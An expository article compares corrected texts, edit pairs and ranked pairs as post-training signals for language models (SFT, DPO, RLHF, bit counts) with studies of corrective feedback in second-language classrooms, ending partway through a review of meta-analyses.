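# Corrected outputs and ranked pairs as training signals for language models

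## What a correction and a ranking each tell a model

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of writing. They then adjust its behaviour in post-training, much of which relies on people's reactions to answers the model has written. A person can correct an answer, which gives the developer a better version of the same text, or rank it against another answer and record which is better. Researchers have to choose between these kinds of feedback, and the training algorithm has only the stored record to work from.

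Most providers still depend heavily on rankings through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that they disclose little about the process. RLHF fits a scoring model to people's choices, then trains the language model to score well. AI judges that apply written rubrics now work beside the human ones, as *PReMISE* (2026) describes. Where a program can check the result, developers increasingly reward that outcome alone, according to Zhang's *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026). Developers use human edits less. *JudgmentBench* (2026) lists rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks without automatic checks, and some of the edits collected are used to train a separate editing model, as in *HelpSteer3* (2025).

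### One wrong date, three records

Suppose a user asks who first climbed Mount Everest, and when. The model answers, "Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay first reached the summit of Everest on 29 May 1954, as members of a British expedition led by John Hunt." All of this is right except the year, which was 1953. Depending on what people do with the answer, a developer can get any of the following records.

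| Record | Better text | Worse text |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected text alone | The same answer with "1953" | None |
| Edit pair | The same answer with "1953" | The original answer |
| Ranked pair | "The first confirmed ascent came in 1953. Hillary, a beekeeper from New Zealand, and Tenzing, a Sherpa climber, took the South Col route and stayed about fifteen minutes at the top." | The original answer |

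The corrected text and the edit pair take the editor the same effort and differ only in whether somebody kept the faulty draft. The ranked pair needs a second answer, which the same model or another one wrote without reference to the first, and a judge to choose between them. Here the second answer has the correct year, but it also has two sentences instead of one, omits the day and month, leaves out John Hunt and mentions a beekeeper. The judge may have chosen it for the correct year or because they liked the detail about the beekeeper. A judge who did not know the year could easily have chosen the original, because it gives a full date.

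Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* that when the two answers in a preference pair are written independently, the differences between them are often stylistic, and training may focus on those. To address this, they had GPT-4 rewrite the losing answer only where it fell short, using the winning answer as a guide. This turns a ranked pair into something close to an edit pair.

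### Log-probability and the two losses

At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, a tiny number for any answer of normal length, so researchers work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \log \pi_\theta(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2) + \cdots$$

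Here $x$ is the user's request, $y$ is the answer, and $y_1, y_2, y_3, \dots$ are the answer's tokens in order. The bar means "given", so each token's probability depends on the request and the tokens before it. $\pi_\theta$ is the model, and $\theta$ is its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 have a joint probability of 0.04 and a log-probability of about −3.2, most of which comes from the unlikely third token.

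Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the log-probability of a target text. A loss is a number that training tries to make small, and the SFT loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of requests and target texts and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it. Because the log-probability is a sum, every token contributes its own term.

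SFT on the corrected Everest answer pushes down the probability of "1954", even though that year appears nowhere in the record. Suppose the year is a single token, and that after "29 May" the model had given 1954 a probability of 0.6 and 1953 a probability of 0.1. The slope of the loss then pushes the model's raw score for 1953 up with a force of 0.9 (one minus its probability) and the score for 1954 down with a force of 0.6, while all the other tokens share the remaining 0.3 of the downward push. Where the model was already 95% sure of the target word, the upward push is only 0.05. The model chose the other words in a lightly edited text itself, so much of the pressure can fall on the corrected word even though nobody marked it.

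SFT's weakness is that it treats every departure from the target the same way. If the editor had also changed "29 May" to "May 29" out of habit, SFT would have trained the model to drop the old order in the same way as the wrong year. And if the editor had overlooked a second error, SFT would have reinforced it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both texts of a pair. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from a standard model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that each answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a judge preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. RLHF estimates those scores and then trains the model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best possible model under that arrangement has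 a known form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives $r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$. Computing $Z(x)$ would be hopelessly expensive, since it runs over every possible answer. But it depends on the request alone, so it vanishes when one score is subtracted from the other. That leaves a loss that needs no separate scoring model. Write $g(y)$ for an answer's log-ratio, the amount by which training has raised its log-probability above the starting model's:

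$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, g(y_w) - \beta\, g(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ now holds triples of a request, the better answer $y_w$ and the worse answer $y_l$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training changes $\pi_\theta$ and leaves $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ fixed.

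At the start of training, the two models are identical, both log-ratios are zero, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the better answer by 2 and lowers that of the worse one by 3. The gap grows by 5, and the loss falls to about 0.47. The loss would be the same if the better answer's log-probability had fallen by 1 and the worse one's by 6. Likelihood displacement, a drop in the probability of the preferred text during training, can therefore occur while the loss improves. Training pushes hardest on a pair while the model still orders it wrongly, and less as the order becomes correct. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

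The formula works very differently on an edit pair and a ranked pair. In the Everest edit pair, both answers open with the same fourteen words in the same context, so the terms for those words are equal and cancel. The first terms that do not cancel are those for 1953 and 1954. The terms for the words after the year do not cancel perfectly, because those words follow different years, but the differences are usually small. In the ranked pair, the answers differ from the first word, so DPO pushes towards everything in the second answer, including the beekeeper, and away from everything in the first, including "29 May".

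### Credit assignment and on-policy data

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of an output deserve praise or blame. It is most severe when the only feedback is one score at the end. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a single final reward for a long answer leaves it unclear which tokens caused success or failure, and that some widely used methods give every token the same credit. Zhang observes that when agents (models that work through many steps with tools) are trained under such methods, one wrong action early on receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

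Researchers disagree about whether DPO has this problem. Jiang and colleagues say it does, because the loss adds up the log-ratios of all tokens as if each mattered equally. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) report a more hopeful result in *From r to Q*. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Then they planted two errors in a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing a salary of 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management one. For each token they computed $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the token's share of the learned score. The planted errors stood out, and the other tokens kept roughly the same values as in the correct summary.

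The two positions are compatible. Within one ranked pair, DPO cannot distinguish the wrong year from the beekeeper. Over many thousands of pairs, incidental details like the beekeeper appear on both sides and their effects largely cancel, while factual errors appear more often on the losing side. Training on the whole dataset can therefore separate the two, which no single pair could do. It is harder to say how well this works in practice, because the evidence from the summaries is a handful of examples that the researchers inspected by eye. Edit pairs might avoid the need for the many extra comparisons that average out incidental details.

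Training data also differ in where the text came from. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, calls training on-policy when it uses the model's own samples and off-policy when the model imitates text from an outside source. Imitating outside text can work poorly because it shows what to do in situations the model may never reach. An expert's essay doesn't show how to recover from the model's typical mistake in its second sentence, and once the model has made that mistake, it drifts further and further from what it saw in training. The report compares the model to a novice who studies a grandmaster's games but never reaches those positions in play.

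A minimal edit is close to on-policy. The model wrote everything up to the wrong year, so the correction comes at a point the model actually reaches. Heavier editing weakens this advantage. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) trained models on edited summaries of hospital stays, using a two-stage simulation in place of human editors. In its training data, editing lengthened the drafts of one model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, from an average of 107 words to 305, so most of the words in the edited summaries were not the model's own.

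In the standard DPO recipe, ranked pairs are fully on-policy because the starting model writes both answers. But developers often prefer to reuse public collections of comparisons, whose answers came from other models. In that case, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues recommend first running SFT on the preferred answers to narrow the mismatch.

### Counting the bits

Information theory gives a rough way to compare how much each kind of feedback can carry. Picking out one of $N$ equally likely possibilities takes $\log_2 N$ bits. A comparison of two answers has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most 1 bit. Four answers can stand in 24 different orders, and a full ranking of them carries at most $\log_2 24$, about 4.6 bits. (The ranking yields six pairs but not six bits. If A beats B and B beats C, the result of A against C is no news.)

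If an answer of 100 tokens has one wrong token, identifying its position takes $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits. Identifying the right token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes another 16.6 bits. A correction can therefore carry up to about 23 bits, while an editor who only highlights the error supplies up to about 6.6.

These figures are upper bounds, and the one for corrections is especially loose because it assumes the model had no information about where the error was or what should replace it. Learning something that the model had given probability $p$ yields $-\log_2 p$ bits. If the model already gave 1953 a probability of 10%, the replacement carries only about 3.3 bits, not 16.6. The position is also partly predictable, since factual errors occur in names and numbers far more often than in words like "the". If the error was equally likely to be in any of five tokens, its location carries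 about 2.3 bits, for a total of 5.6. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) makes a similar adjustment for ordinary next-token training, from about 16 bits per token before the model has learned anything to roughly 3 once training is well under way.

Comparisons also convey less than their maximum of one bit. If everyone could have predicted the winner with 90% confidence, the result conveys about half a bit on average. Careless judges reduce the information further. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, studied the choices that ChatGPT users make when shown two answers side by side, and modelled each user as somewhere between a perfect judge and one who chooses at random. If all attentive people would agree on the better answer, a user exactly halfway between the two would pick it three times in four, and each choice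 would convey less than a fifth of a bit.

So a correction usually still carries more information than a ranking, but by a factor closer to five or ten than to twenty-three. Even this adjusted figure is a poor guide to how much a model learns. Training may fail to extract the information, or the information may concern something unimportant, like an editor's comma preferences, whereas a single bit about which of two whole answers people find more useful can affect thousands of later answers. The count also leaves out annotation time, and without it nobody can tell which signal is more useful per hour of annotators' work.

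Some experimental evidence suggests that denser feedback teaches faster. Thinking Machines trained an open model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, with one score per attempt. They then used the trained model as a teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy wrote its own solutions, and the teacher scored every token. The copy reached the teacher's level in under 10 training steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and used 50 to 100 times less computation. Several laboratories now use the method at scale. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten specialised teachers, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026).

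The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of dense feedback, though, because the teacher already had the solution that reinforcement learning had spent most of its effort searching for. A human editor also changes only a word here and there and does not grade every token. Sparse feedback, meanwhile, works better than one would expect from the arithmetic. A reward that is often just success or failure, given after an attempt of perhaps hundreds of thousands of tokens, still produces capable models. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) takes its title from this puzzle.

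### The same signals in a classroom

Researchers on second-language learning have terms for these differences. Ellis, Loewen and Erlam (2006), in *Implicit and Explicit Corrective Feedback and the Acquisition of L2 Grammar*, distinguish positive evidence, or information about what is correct in a language, from negative evidence, or information about what is incorrect. If a pupil says "He goed home," hearing "He went home" provides positive evidence, and being told that "goed" is wrong provides negative evidence.

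A teacher who replies "Oh, he went home?" has given a recast, a correct rewording of the pupil's sentence with no sign that anything was wrong with it. The pupil gets positive evidence and perhaps nothing more. With an explicit correction, for which Ellis and colleagues give the example "No, not goed—went", the pupil gets both kinds. A classroom prompt signals the error and leaves the repair to the pupil. "You need past tense" is a prompt of this sort, and it supplies negative evidence only. (The word has nothing to do here with the text that a user types into a language model.)

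| Classroom feedback | Nearest training signal | Shows that something was wrong | Supplies the right form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recast | SFT on the corrected text | No | Yes |
| Explicit correction | Edit pair | Yes | Yes |
| Classroom prompt | Error marking, or a low score | Yes | No |

The ranked pair has no close counterpart in teaching. A teacher would have to show a pupil two complete essays and say only that the second was better.

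The table's analogy breaks down in several places. A pupil who hears a prompt can try again at once and gets practice from the attempt, whereas training on a low score just makes that output less likely, without the model repairing it. A pupil who hears a recast has just spoken the faulty sentence and can compare the two. An SFT record doesn't include the faulty draft, so the only trace of the old wording is in the model's own probabilities, which still favour it.

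The largest difference is that a human learner may not notice a correction. Ellis and colleagues discuss a theory that feedback works only if the learner recognises it as a correction and locates the error, and they cite evidence that learners often fail to perceive recasts of their grammar as corrections. This can't happen in SFT or DPO, where every token of the record enters the calculation. With pupils, an observer has to look for signs that they noticed the correction. Lyster and Ranta, in *Corrective Feedback and Learner Uptake* (1997), looked at the pupil's immediate response to feedback, which they called uptake. Uptake that corrects the error is called repair.

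## Which corrections pupils acted on in French immersion lessons

Lyster and Ranta studied French immersion classes around Montreal, in which children who mostly spoke another language at home learned ordinary school subjects in French. They recorded four teachers, three with fourth-grade classes and one with a mixed fourth- and fifth-grade class, and analysed 27 lessons, or 18.3 hours of talk. Fourteen were science, social studies or mathematics lessons, and thirteen were French lessons built around a theme, such as writing letters to companies. The researchers left out formal grammar lessons because they wanted to see how teachers handled mistakes while the class was discussing something else. The teachers knew the study was about classroom talk but not that it was about correction.

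The coding scheme records whether the teacher responds to each pupil error and, if so, whether a pupil then reacts (uptake). Uptake counts as repair when the pupil or a classmate produces the right form. Any other reaction is coded as "needs repair", including a plain "yes", a hesitation, the same mistake again or a partial correction. Of 3,268 pupil turns, 1,104 contained an error, an unrequested use of English or a failed repair. Teachers responded to 686 of these. Pupils reacted 377 times and corrected the error 184 times, about one in six of the 1,104 turns.

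The teachers responded in six ways:

- Recast: a pupil offered "L'eau érable?" for maple sap, and the teacher said, "L'eau d'érable. C'est bien."
- Explicit correction: a pupil described cutting straws into different *grosseurs* (thicknesses), and the teacher asked for *longueurs* (lengths), adding "Pas grosseurs."
- Elicitation: the teacher asks for the right form or leaves a gap for it. After "Le chien peut court" ("The dog can runs"), the teacher said, "Le chien peut…"
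- Metalinguistic feedback: the teacher comments on the form without correcting it. After "Le éléphant gronde" ("The elephant growls"), the teacher asked whether one says *le éléphant*.
- Clarification request: the teacher signals a problem in understanding. A pupil used the masculine *celui* for a groundhog, heard "Pardon?" and changed it to the feminine *celle*.
- Repetition: the teacher repeats the error, usually in a questioning tone. "Le girafe?" brought the reply "Le girafe?", because the French word for giraffe is feminine.

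The last four are all classroom prompts.

| Type of feedback | Share of all feedback | Pupils reacted (uptake) | Pupils put the error right (repair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recast | 55% | 31% | 18% |
| Elicitation | 14% | 100% | 46% |
| Clarification request | 11% | 88% | 27% |
| Metalinguistic feedback | 8% | 86% | 45% |
| Explicit correction | 7% | 50% | 36% |
| Repetition | 5% | 78% | 31% |

The uptake column favours prompts by design, because prompts ask for a reply. A teacher who stops mid-sentence is waiting for one, and the coding rules describe elicitation as a move after which uptake is "clearly expected". A reply can also count as uptake without containing the correct form. If a teacher asks "Do we say *le éléphant*?" and a pupil answers "no", that is uptake, although nobody has yet said *l'éléphant*.

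Repair is a fairer measure, and the four kinds of prompt together still led to it about twice as often as recasts did (38% against 18%). But a pupil can only repair an error after "Pardon?" if they or a classmate already know the right form. Prompts therefore give practice in retrieving half-learned forms, as Lyster and Ranta point out. A recast can supply a form that the pupil has never met, and the pupil may learn it without showing it at the time.

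The difference between recasts and explicit corrections is the closest parallel to the difference between training on corrected text alone and training on an edit pair. Pupils repaired their errors twice as often after explicit corrections as after recasts. But there were only 50 explicit corrections, and the teachers chose which errors to correct explicitly.

### Why recasts were common and easy to miss

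A recast is quick, lets the lesson continue, and suits pupils who don't yet know enough French to correct themselves. The teacher whose pupils had been in immersion since first grade used recasts for 39% of her feedback, while the other three, whose pupils had only recently started, used them for 60% to 68%.

A recast can sound like agreement. Lyster's *Form in immersion classroom discourse* gives another exchange from the teacher who discussed maple sap. When the teacher asked what a hen's young are called, a pupil correctly said "Des poussins", and the teacher replied, "Des poussins, c'est bien." The pupil who made the error about maple sap heard the same kind of reply, including the praise. Lyster found that teachers were equally likely to express approval after recasting an error, repeating a correct sentence, or letting an error pass.

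In *The classroom and immersion pedagogy* (1997), Lyster reports that teachers also repeated correct sentences more often (after 19% of all pupil turns) than they recast faulty ones (after 11%). The repetitions and recasts had nearly identical mixes of statements and questions. But pupils must have been able to tell some of them apart, because they reacted to 31% of recasts and only 5% of repetitions.

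Hearing the original error helps people tell recasts from repetitions. In *Learners' interpretations of recasts* (2006), advanced students of English watched video clips of a teacher responding to a learner and judged whether each response was a recast or a repetition. Half the design used clips with the learner's faulty sentence cut out, and the students who saw those were worse at recognising recasts, since the correct sentence alone gave them little indication that it was a correction.

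Some pupils who stayed silent after a recast may still have noticed the correction, though. In 75% of the cases where feedback drew no uptake, the teacher had moved the lesson on, so the pupil often had no chance to respond. Some learners may also respond too quietly to be heard. Lyster and Ranta (2013), in *The Case for Variety in Corrective Feedback Research*, mention a study in which four adults wore lapel microphones in class and tended to repeat recasts to themselves. In the Montreal classrooms, only the teacher wore a microphone, and two or three others around the room recorded the pupils.

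### Grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation

The overall figures combine different kinds of error. In *Negotiation of Form, Recasts, and Explicit Correction in Relation to Error Types* (1998), Lyster sorted 921 errors from the same lessons by type: 457 of grammar, 167 of vocabulary, 148 of pronunciation and 149 unrequested uses of English. Teachers responded to 80% of the vocabulary errors, 70% of the pronunciation errors and 56% of the grammar errors. Of the errors that received feedback, pupils repaired 62% in pronunciation, 41% in vocabulary and 22% in grammar.

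Teachers also matched their feedback to the error. They mostly recast grammar and pronunciation and used prompts for vocabulary.

| Type of error | Recasts | Repairs after a recast | Classroom prompts | Repairs after a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 185 | 19 | 69 | 34 |
| Vocabulary | 50 | 8 | 73 | 44 |
| Pronunciation | 67 | 39 | 24 | 15 |

Recasts did badly overall partly because teachers used them most on grammar errors, which pupils repaired least often. But prompts also did far better than recasts when grammar and vocabulary errors are considered separately.

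For pronunciation, Lyster concludes that teachers were right to rely on recasts, because 61% of the repairs followed one. But teachers used almost three times as many recasts as prompts there. Relative to how often teachers used them, the two did about equally well, with 39 repairs to 67 recasts and 15 repairs to 24 prompts. (These ratios are rough. Lyster counted only the first feedback on each error, but credited a repair to the last feedback before it, and 46 of the 186 repairs took more than one attempt.)

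Recasts may have worked for pronunciation because their purpose was obvious. About half of the pronunciation errors happened while pupils were reading aloud, and a teacher who interrupts a reader to say one word differently is almost certainly correcting it. When a teacher recast a vocabulary error, the pupil could mistake the new word for a synonym. A recast of a grammar error could seem to confirm what the pupil had said, because the teacher had usually understood the message.

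The breakdown also slightly weakens the case for explicit correction. Of the 34 explicit corrections in this count, 13 dealt with pronunciation errors, which pupils repaired most readily, and 10 of those 13 led to repairs. Pupils repaired 3 of the 10 vocabulary errors that were explicitly corrected, and all 3 of the grammar errors. Explicit correction still did better than recasts for each kind of error, but these numbers are too small to show how much better.

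### Adult classes

Adults study a language more deliberately than nine-year-olds, and Panova and Lyster (2002) predicted in *Patterns of Corrective Feedback and Uptake in an Adult ESL Classroom* that adults would notice recasts more. They analysed ten hours of lessons in one English class in Montreal, with 25 students aged 17 to 55, most of them from Haiti and close to beginners. Recasts again made up 55% of the feedback, and translations of what students had said in French made up another 22%.

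The prediction was only half right. Students reacted to 40% of recasts, more than the children had, but repaired their errors after only 13%. They made repairs after 11 of 15 elicitations and after 5 of the 6 times the teacher repeated the error. None of the nine explicit corrections led to a repair, which is a reason not to rely much on the children's 36%.

One student produced 53% of all the repairs that followed recasts, so the rest of the class responded to recasts even less than the average suggests. This student spoke more than most of the class, possibly because his English was better. After the first lesson the researchers observed, he asked the teacher why she did not correct his errors.

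Adults learning English responded differently. In *Corrective Feedback and Learner Uptake in Adult ESL Classrooms*, Suzuki applied nearly the same coding to 21 hours of lessons in New York, with 31 students and three trainee teachers. Recasts made up 60% of the feedback. Students repaired their errors after 65% of the recasts, and only 6% of recasts drew no reaction.

Some of this difference comes from the kinds of errors corrected. In New York, 41 of 72 recasts dealt with pronunciation, compared with 67 of 334 in the immersion classes. If the New York students had repaired each kind of error at roughly the immersion pupils' rates, they would have made repairs after about 39% of recasts, so the mix of errors explains less than half of the gap. The New York recordings also included grammar lessons, in which students expect the teacher to be listening for mistakes.

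### Japanese immersion

Lyster and Mori (2006), in *Interactional Feedback and Instructional Counterbalance*, tested the importance of the setting more directly by comparing the Montreal recordings with 14.8 hours from three Japanese immersion classes in the United States. These were fourth- and fifth-grade classes in which English-speaking children spent about half the school day in Japanese. Teachers in both places preferred recasts, which made up 54% of feedback in the French classes (on a slightly different count from the original study) and 65% in the Japanese ones, but the pupils responded differently in the two settings.

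| Type of feedback | French: uptake | French: repair | Japanese: uptake | Japanese: repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recast | 32% | 19% | 72% | 50% |
| Explicit correction | 50% | 35% | 75% | 50% |
| Classroom prompt | 88% | 38% | 89% | 42% |

Prompts were almost equally effective in both settings, but recasts were more than twice as effective in the Japanese classes. Recasts preceded 68% of all repairs in the Japanese classes and 38% in the French classes. Pupils in the Japanese classes also repaired their errors as often after a recast as after an explicit correction, so telling them outright that they had made a mistake seems not to have made repair more likely.

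Lyster and Mori looked for the reason in how the classes spent their time. The Japanese classes spent 17% of it repeating phrases in chorus after the teacher, which the French classes never did. Activities devoted only to speaking, mainly repetition and reading aloud, took up 22% of the time in the Japanese classes and 5% in the French classes. A pupil used to repeating what the teacher says would naturally repeat a recast as well. Lessons mainly about language took up only 7% of the time in the Japanese classes, against 32% in the French classes, so the reason wasn't that the Japanese teachers talked more about language.

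The researchers also suggest, more speculatively, that Japanese may make children attend to form because it is so unlike English. Children in the United States also rarely hear Japanese outside school, whereas children in Montreal hear French all around them. The study can't separate these explanations. Two teachers taught all three Japanese classes, so their personal habits could account for much of the difference. The analysis also did not break the errors down by type.

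The choral practice also makes the high repair rate harder to interpret. After a recast, pupils can only repair their mistake by repeating what the teacher has just said, and children drilled in repeating the teacher may do so without realising they had made a mistake. In one Montreal exchange that Lyster and Mori quote, a pupil said that his grandmother "a jamais allé" to a museum, heard the correct "était jamais allée" and went on with his story without repeating it. A pupil in a Japanese class might have repeated the phrase without learning any more from it.

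Lyster and Mori review one laboratory study suggesting that such repetition might be unrelated to later progress, and three other studies linking it to noticing the correction or to better results on later tests. Lyster and Ranta had called any claim about learning based on their own data "speculative", because they recorded only what pupils said immediately after the feedback.

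## Experiments on recasts and explicit feedback

A learner who corrects an error right after feedback may make it again the next week, so researchers measure learning by giving groups of learners different feedback on the same grammatical form and testing them afterwards.

### An explanation, "wrong", the right answer, or "are you sure?"

Carroll and Swain (1993), in *Explicit and Implicit Negative Feedback*, worked with 100 Spanish-speaking adults who were learning English. Their target was the dative alternation, which lets English speakers turn "She gave a book to Tom" into "She gave Tom a book". Learners tend to extend this to verbs that don't allow it, as in "She explained Tom the rule". The researchers taught everyone the alternation as a simple change of structure. What a learner then heard after making an error depended on the group:

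- an explanation of the rule about which verbs alternate
- a statement that the answer was wrong, and nothing more
- the correct sentence
- a question asking whether they were sure
- no feedback (the comparison group).

Kim reports in *The Comparative Fallacy in SLA Literature* (SLA is second-language acquisition) that the learners worked through 48 items, some with feedback and some without. They then took a recall test on the same items in random order, and a second one a week later. All four feedback groups beat the comparison group on both tests, and the explanation group did considerably better than the other three.

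The group that heard only "wrong" is the closest case in this research to a model trained on a score alone, and it did learn something. But "wrong" was unusually informative in this task because the main thing to learn about each verb was whether it alternates. A learner who said "She explained Tom the rule" and heard that this was wrong could work out that *explain* doesn't alternate. The same feedback on a long answer with one wrong date would be consistent with many more possible errors. The question "are you sure?" may have told learners as much as "wrong" did, since it came only after errors.

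Neither Kim nor Ellis and colleagues, who also review the experiment, report any advantage for hearing the correct sentence over hearing "wrong". Sato points out in *Constitution of form-orientation* that the researchers had told the learners to expect a correct version whenever they made an error. These recasts therefore worked much like explicit corrections, so the lack of an advantage isn't due to learners mistaking them for agreement.

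Kim mainly criticizes the researchers for counting only correct answers. A learner could score well by guessing, or by following a rule of their own that happened to fit the test items.

Carroll dealt with part of this problem in 2001 by testing whether learners could generalise beyond the corrected items. She gave the same kinds of feedback to 100 adults who were learning to form nouns from English verbs. Every kind, including recasts, helped with the words that had received feedback, but only the explanation and the indirect question helped learners generalise. Kim and Mathes repeated the dative experiment the same year with 20 Korean adults and found no significant difference between explanation and recasts, though a study that small could easily miss one.

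Negative evidence on its own did much worse in Leeman's 2003 experiment. She worked one-to-one with 74 first-year university students of Spanish, who had to make adjectives agree with nouns. One group heard recasts, and another learned that there was a problem but never heard the right form. A third received no feedback but met correct forms that Leeman had made more noticeable. The recast group and the noticeable-forms group both beat the control group and did about equally well. The group that only learned of a problem did not beat the control group on any measure. Recasts may therefore have worked here mainly because they drew attention to the right form, rather than because they hinted that the learner had been wrong. Many Spanish adjectives have four endings, which may also explain why learning only that there was a problem helped less here than with the dative.

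### French gender in immersion classes

Lyster's 2004 experiment compared recasts and prompts in the kind of classroom he had earlier observed. It involved 179 fifth-grade pupils in eight French immersion classes. The pupils had to choose the right article for French nouns, which are all masculine or feminine. Three groups had lessons and practice activities that drew attention to grammatical gender. Teachers recast errors in one group, used prompts in another, and gave no feedback in the third. A fourth group had no such lessons.

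Teachers in the prompt group could use any of the four kinds of prompt from the Montreal lessons. The pupils took four tests after the lessons and again eight weeks later, which makes eight comparisons with the group that had no gender lessons.

| Group | Comparisons in which it beat the group without gender lessons |
|---|---|
| Lessons and prompts | 8 of 8 |
| Lessons and recasts | 5 of 8 |
| Lessons without feedback | 4 of 8 |

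By this count, recasts added little to the lessons themselves, but the measure is crude because a narrow miss and a complete failure count the same. Accounts of the direct comparison between prompts and recasts also differ. Lyster and Ranta report that recasts were as effective as prompts when pupils spoke and less effective only when they wrote. Ellis and colleagues list no statistically significant difference between the two groups in their summary, but write in their discussion that the prompt group did better on both occasions. The evidence that prompts work better than no feedback is therefore firmer than the evidence that they work better than recasts.

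The choice of grammatical gender as the target again favours negative evidence, because a pupil who says "le girafe" and hears that the article is wrong has only one other gender to try. The teachers may also have affected the results. Sato notes that Lyster asked them to choose the treatment closest to their usual practice. This made the feedback natural, but teachers who habitually prompt may differ in other relevant ways from those who habitually recast.

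### An hour on the English past tense

Ellis and colleagues compared recasts with grammatical explanation in three classes at a private language school in New Zealand. The 34 students had an average age of 25, and most came from East Asia. The target was the regular past tense ending *-ed*, which the students knew as a rule but often left out when speaking.

Two classes of 12 students each spent an hour, split over two days, on storytelling tasks, first retelling a short story from pictures and later describing a character's day off. The same researcher taught both classes. When a student in the recast class said "they follow him", the researcher replied "Followed". When a student in the explanation class said "He kiss her", the researcher replied "Kiss—you need past tense." A third class, with 10 students, continued its normal lessons.

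The most informative test was oral. Students heard statements such as "Everyone liked the movie *Star Wars*", said whether they agreed, and then repeated each one in correct English. Some statements contained errors, which they had to correct. Because students had to respond quickly while thinking about meaning, the researchers took the test to measure knowledge that students could use without consciously applying a rule. This table gives the percentage correct before the lessons, the day after them and about two weeks later.

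| Class | All verbs | Verbs from the lessons | New verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 39 → 50 → 69 | 48 → 66 → 78 | 32 → 37 → 63 |
| Recasts | 24 → 36 → 44 | 25 → 47 → 58 | 23 → 29 → 35 |
| Normal lessons | 25 → 32 → 33 | 21 → 38 → 42 | 27 → 27 → 27 |

The explanation class began well ahead, so the researchers adjusted for the earlier scores. The day after the lessons, the classes did not differ significantly after this adjustment. Two weeks later, the explanation class was significantly ahead of both other classes. It was also ahead of the recast class on a written test in which students judged whether sentences were grammatical. The recast class had received more feedback (52 recasts, compared with 40 explanations).

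The recast and explanation classes differed mainly on new verbs. On verbs from the lessons, the recast class gained 33 points and the explanation class 30. On new verbs, the recast class gained 12 and the explanation class 31. Carroll's experiment had produced a similar pattern. A recast of "follow" shows how to correct that one verb, while "you need past tense" applies to every verb. But each of these scores rests on a handful of test sentences, and the class with no special lessons also gained 21 points on the lesson verbs. All three versions of the test used the same sentences in a different order, so repetition may account for some of the improvement.

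The teacher in this experiment named the problem but withheld the answer, so no student heard anything like "No, not kiss—kissed." The experiment therefore did not test explicit correction, although the article at one point describes the treatment as "explicit error correction". In terms of training signals, it compared something like the corrected text alone with something like error marking plus a reason, so it cannot show whether a correction works better when the learner is also told that the original was wrong.

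In 2003, Havranek and Cesnik followed about 1,700 corrections in ordinary English lessons for 207 university students, then tested the students on the corrected items. Getting students to correct themselves worked best, followed by rejecting the error and supplying the right form. A recast alone worked least well. The ranking supports explicit correction over recasts, but teachers chose how to respond to each error and may have been more explicit about errors that were easier to fix. The psychologist Matthew Saxton's experiment with young children controlled the comparison better.

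### Pooled results

Meta-analyses combine experiments by converting their results into effect sizes, which express a difference in standard deviations. By the usual convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. Three meta-analyses dominate this field. All find that feedback helps, but their results for recasts differ.

Mackey and Goo (2007) analyzed research on conversational interaction and found that recasts were beneficial. Effects were significantly larger in laboratories than in classrooms. Lyster and Ranta point out that the analysis included too few comparisons to rank recasts against other feedback.

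Li's 2010 meta-analysis of 33 studies found a medium overall effect for feedback. Effects were again larger in laboratories than in classrooms. The advantage of explicit feedback shrank over time, while the effect of implicit feedback, the category recasts usually belong to, lasted better.

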